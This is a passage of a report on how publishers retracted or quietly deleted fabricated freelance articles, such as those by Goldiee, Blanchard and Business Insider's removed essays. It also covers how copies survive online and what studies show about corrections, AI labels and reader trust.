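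The operator would have to decide who counts as a journalist. If it required published articles, it would shut out the newcomers Thomson and Hune-Brown worry about. It could instead confirm only the person's identity and leave the editor to judge the work. For a writer who needs a pseudonym, the portal could keep the real name private and tell editors only that it had verified one. Some writers would reasonably refuse, because a database of pseudonymous journalists' real names would be valuable to the governments they write about.

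## What publishers do after a fabrication is found

Publishers that ran false articles usually removed them soon after someone raised concerns. Some then told readers exactly what had gone wrong, while others left only a dead link. An editor who looks up a new writer can therefore find only what previously deceived publishers chose to disclose.

### From a dead link to a full apology

Outrider was the least open at first. The Local reports that after Hune-Brown asked about Goldiee's article on climate change memes, its page returned a 404 error. Readers couldn't tell whether Outrider had found a fault in the article or lost it while rebuilding the website. Juliet Pinto, the misquoted professor, had no notice to show a colleague who remembered the quotation. Another editor checking Goldiee's clips would have seen a broken link, which honest freelancers often have too. Outrider later posted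 a notice saying that the article had not met its editorial standards and that the publication regretted the error.

Business Insider and PS used similar wording but did not express regret. Such a note is better than an error page because it confirms that the publisher removed the article on purpose. But readers can't tell from it what was wrong, since an article can fall short of "standards" through invented people, copied paragraphs or an undisclosed gift from a hotel. At PS the problem was copying, but other editors learned this only by writing to Nancy Einhart, who no longer worked there.

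Wired's first notice about Margaux Blanchard's wedding story gave equally little detail. Wired later published a frank post, but only after Tobitt had exposed Blanchard on 21 August 2025, too late to help the editors Blanchard pitched that summer.

Dwell called its removal of the article a retraction, mentioned an investigation and apologised to readers and to "the sources previously cited within". The designer Young Huh could show that apology to a client. But Dwell didn't explain what the investigation had found, so a reader might think the magazine had misreported some advice, when Huh had never spoken to the writer.

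Science's editors gave their reasons in a note that Tobitt quotes. They told readers about the impersonation and the two recycled quotations, and said they had so far found no specific errors. That last detail helps readers who remember the article's claims about the heartbeat and the brain, because a fraudulent author doesn't make the research false. Science is also trying to recover its fee.

The Journal of the Law Society of Scotland went furthest. In his apology, Joshua King named the article and Goldiee, and wrote that the quotations were probably fabricated. He promised to raise the matter with an advisory board of practising lawyers and gave readers an address for questions. From 31 October 2025, an editor who found the apology would have known not to commission Goldiee. But King didn't list the false quotations. Goldiee had also quoted Scotland's justice secretary, who never answered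 Hune-Brown, so readers still can't tell whether the justice secretary's quotes were real.

Kevin Edwards also took the blame, writing in the Mississippi Free Press' *Editor's Note* that "the mistake was mine" and explaining how he had found it. He promised tighter revisions, more columns on Mississippi subjects and more recruitment of writers through local networks. But he named neither the column nor its author, and Plagiarism Today criticised him for both omissions. The column's own page has only a line about standards, so readers who follow an old link learn much less than those who see the editor's note.

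The removed column's byline might have been useful to other editors. The essay that appears to be that column is by "Joseph Wales", supposedly a content writer in rural West Virginia. The same name was on the pitch about London's fried chicken shops, which City AM had traced to a man in Nairobi. Nobody has shown that the two are the same person. But City AM printed the name, so an editor who looked up the West Virginia writer could have found its article and would then have had good reason to ask for a video call.

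Fear of a lawsuit may explain some of the vagueness. The Law Society of Scotland's *When sorry might be the wrong word* (2020) discusses how an apology or retraction can cause difficulties in defamation law, using an English case about a newspaper's retraction of an article on Melania Trump. A freelancer could argue that the note accuses them of lying. Someone using an invented persona is less likely to sue, since they would have to come to court under a real name. Publishers can reduce the risk by reporting only what they have established, for example that three people quoted in the article deny speaking to its author. King similarly presented his conclusion as a belief based on the balance of the evidence.

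Justin Brown of Brown Brothers Media, the company that filled its websites with AI articles under invented names, told Futurism that the false bylines and credentials were "wrong" and that it had stopped using them in May 2026. But Futurism found that the sites still seemed to publish fully AI-generated articles, including personal essays, now credited to an "Editorial Team". The company has since reportedly stopped publishing altogether.

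### Business Insider's 38 essays

After removing Blanchard's two essays, Business Insider searched its archive for others like them. On 2 September 2025 its editor-in-chief, Jamie Heller, told staff in a memo that the site had removed more first-person essays over doubts about the authors' "identity or veracity". *Business Insider EIC* (Roush, 2025) reproduces the memo. Readers who opened those essays found a single sentence about standards, and the public learned the real reason for the removals because somebody leaked the memo.

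Other journalists therefore had to work out for themselves what was wrong with the essays. The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe* used archived copies and reverse image searches. One author claimed to have bought a house near Houston for $245,000 in 2019. The house in her photograph was a new building in Dallas, on sale for $379,000 in 2025, and her interior photographs matched some in a Kenyan Facebook group. "Tim Stevensen" supplied a photograph, supposedly of himself with his daughters, that showed a man who had written about his stepdaughters for a British newspaper.

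An editor could have run the same image searches before publication. They would have been much more useful than an AI detector, since the software The Daily Beast tried did not classify the essays as word-for-word AI text. It is still uncertain whether the writers used AI at all.

Business Insider paid $200 to $300 for such essays, and the ones it deleted ran from April 2024 to August 2025. A company source pointed out that the 38 deleted essays are a tiny share of the roughly 70,000 articles the site publishes each year. The relevant share is of personal essays by outside writers, since the problem was not in the site's news articles. That share must be higher, but the company doesn't seem to have published it.

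The reported totals look inconsistent, partly because journalists counted different things. The Daily Beast found at least 34 deleted essays under 13 bylines, in addition to Blanchard's. It listed 14 names but apparently counted "Nate Giovanni" and "Nathan Giovanni" as one writer. Tobitt gives a total of 38 essays and reports that The Washington Post counted 19 removed author pages. Techdirt's *Business Insider Pulls 40+ Essays After Getting Conned By AI-Using Scammers* (2025) reports 40 or more.

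All these figures fit together if Tobitt's 38 leaves out Blanchard's two essays and the two Giovannis had separate author pages:

| | Essays | Names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Margaux Blanchard | 2 | 1 |
| Counted by The Daily Beast | 34 | 14 |
| Remainder | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 19 |

The remainder comes from subtraction, so the table shows only that the counts could all be right. If the 38 essays include Blanchard's, two are left for four names. That is possible only if Business Insider also removed the pages of authors whose essays it kept or had already deleted.

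Techdirt also describes the bylines as part of one much larger operation. The similar essays and borrowed photographs are consistent with that, but several people could have separately discovered that Business Insider bought personal stories from strangers.

The vague notes may also have been unfair to people with similar names. One deleted byline was "Amarilis J. Yera", and The Daily Beast found a real editor in Puerto Rico called Amaralis Yera, whose professional photograph showed a different woman. Business Insider said in its note only that Yera's work had fallen below its standards, and readers who connected the two names would have learned nothing more. Adding that the site couldn't verify the author's identity would have protected the real editor.

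A publisher can explain a mass removal briefly. CJR's *WNYC removes dozens of articles over attribution issues* (2022) describes how the New York public radio station announced that it had removed 45 stories by one writer. WNYC told readers that 42 contained unattributed passages from other sources and that the writer had already published the other three elsewhere. Business Insider told readers neither the size of the problem nor the kind of fault in its notes.

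Academic journals usually leave a retracted paper online and mark it as retracted, so that readers can see what was wrong. A news publisher could do the same, but the false quotations would stay attached to real people's names and might keep appearing in searches. As a compromise, the publisher could replace the article with a notice that lists its main falsehoods. For example, Young Huh would benefit from a public statement that she never compared corners to little secrets.

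### Copies that stay online

When a publisher deletes a fabricated article, copies can remain on other sites. The Port St. Joe Star ran a column headlined "The cost of American power in the Iran war" by "Ervin B. Hoskins", one of the Iranian operation's invented journalists, and took it down after enquiries from The Washington Post. According to Tobitt, what seems to be the same article also ran in the Apalachicola Times, another Florida paper, and was still live there in October 2026.

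The Star had received the column from its regular supplier, PeaceVoice. News agencies have long sent their customers a notice when they withdraw a story, so that every newspaper can remove its copy. An organisation that distributes columns by email could do the same, since it knows where it sent them. Mina reports that PeaceVoice tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions after the deception came to light, which may prevent future false columns but doesn't withdraw the one it had already sent out.

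Syndication can spread an article far beyond its original publisher. Dozens of small American newspapers carried Goldiee's syndicated list of slang from Black Twitter. Nobody has shown that the list is false, but if somebody did, each paper would have to find out and act separately.

Follow-up articles are harder to withdraw because they belong to other publications. After Wired published Blanchard's article about online weddings, Mashable and Fast Company wrote their own pieces about the weddings. Wired could replace its own page with a notice, but it had no control over theirs. Someone who read only Mashable's version might well have thought the claims were confirmed because a respectable publication had repeated them.

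Search engines keep copies as well, and update them only when they visit the page again. The full text of Wales's essay was still in a web search index months after the Mississippi Free Press removed its column. Archives such as the Wayback Machine keep old versions deliberately. These copies preserve falsehoods, but they also let The Daily Beast check essays that Business Insider had deleted.

Deleting a false article does not change a language model that has already learned from it. One obscure column probably has little effect on the model, but an article that dozens of newspapers reprint is more likely to affect it.

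A chatbot that searches the web is probably the more immediate risk, because it can find a surviving copy and treat it as an ordinary source. The surviving part of Goldiee's Dwell article, for example, includes the job that Beata Heuman supposedly did for a client. A chatbot asked about Heuman's work could repeat that story as fact, although the reporting on Goldiee doesn't document a chatbot doing so. Replacing the error page at the article's original address with a clear notice would at least give the chatbot contrary evidence to find.

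### Labels, corrections and trust

People may keep using false information even after reading a correction. In experiments published in 1994, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read reports about a warehouse fire. Early reports mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants still blamed those materials for the fire, even though they remembered the correction. They did so less often if the reports offered another cause, such as arson.

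This suggests that a retraction notice should explain how the false article came about. Readers who are told that the writer invented the interviews can understand how a detailed, plausible story could be false. If the notice only mentions editorial standards, some may decide that the story was basically true but badly edited.

Publishers have a selfish reason to say little. In 2023 Julia Freitag, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reported an experiment with American participants in which news outlets' corrections on social media made people's beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the outlet. This is a reason for silence only if readers would not otherwise learn of the mistake. Once Press Gazette or The Local has exposed a fabrication, an outlet that stays vague may lose trust anyway, and its readers will be less well informed.

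Readers also react badly to AI labels. Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon showed about 1,500 Americans AI-generated news articles, with or without a label. People who saw the label rated the news organisation roughly half a point lower on an 11-point trust scale, although they didn't find the articles less accurate or fair. Listing the article's sources largely removed the effect. That is encouraging for honest publishers, because a reporter who has done the reporting can supply such a list.

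In two experiments published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested labels on headlines with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it was less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. Participants tended to assume that "AI-generated" meant no human had been involved. That assumption would be unfair to Ricardo Hausmann, who had AI condense his own draft. The Financial Times avoided this problem by telling readers what the AI had done.

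Surveys show a similar preference for human work. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey on generative AI and news, which covered six countries including the United States, Britain and Japan, 62% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by humans and 12% with news made entirely by AI. Only 33% thought journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. Across the 48 markets in the institute's 2025 Digital News Report, 40% of people trusted most news most of the time, the same share as in the two previous years.

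None of these studies measures how a scandal like Goldiee's or Blanchard's affects trust. The experiments tested labels and corrections, and the institute did the fieldwork for its 2025 Digital News Report before anyone had exposed either writer. To test the effect directly, researchers would need to ask the same readers how much they trusted Wired or Dwell before and after the news broke, and compare them with readers of similar magazines that had not been deceived. They would have to run the first survey before knowing which magazine would be caught publishing a fabrication.

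Ordinary trust surveys are too coarse to measure a small loss of trust after one fabricated article. A typical national sample of 2,000 respondents has a margin of error of about two percentage points. If one reader in a hundred stopped trusting The Guardian because of one false essay, the survey would probably not detect the change.
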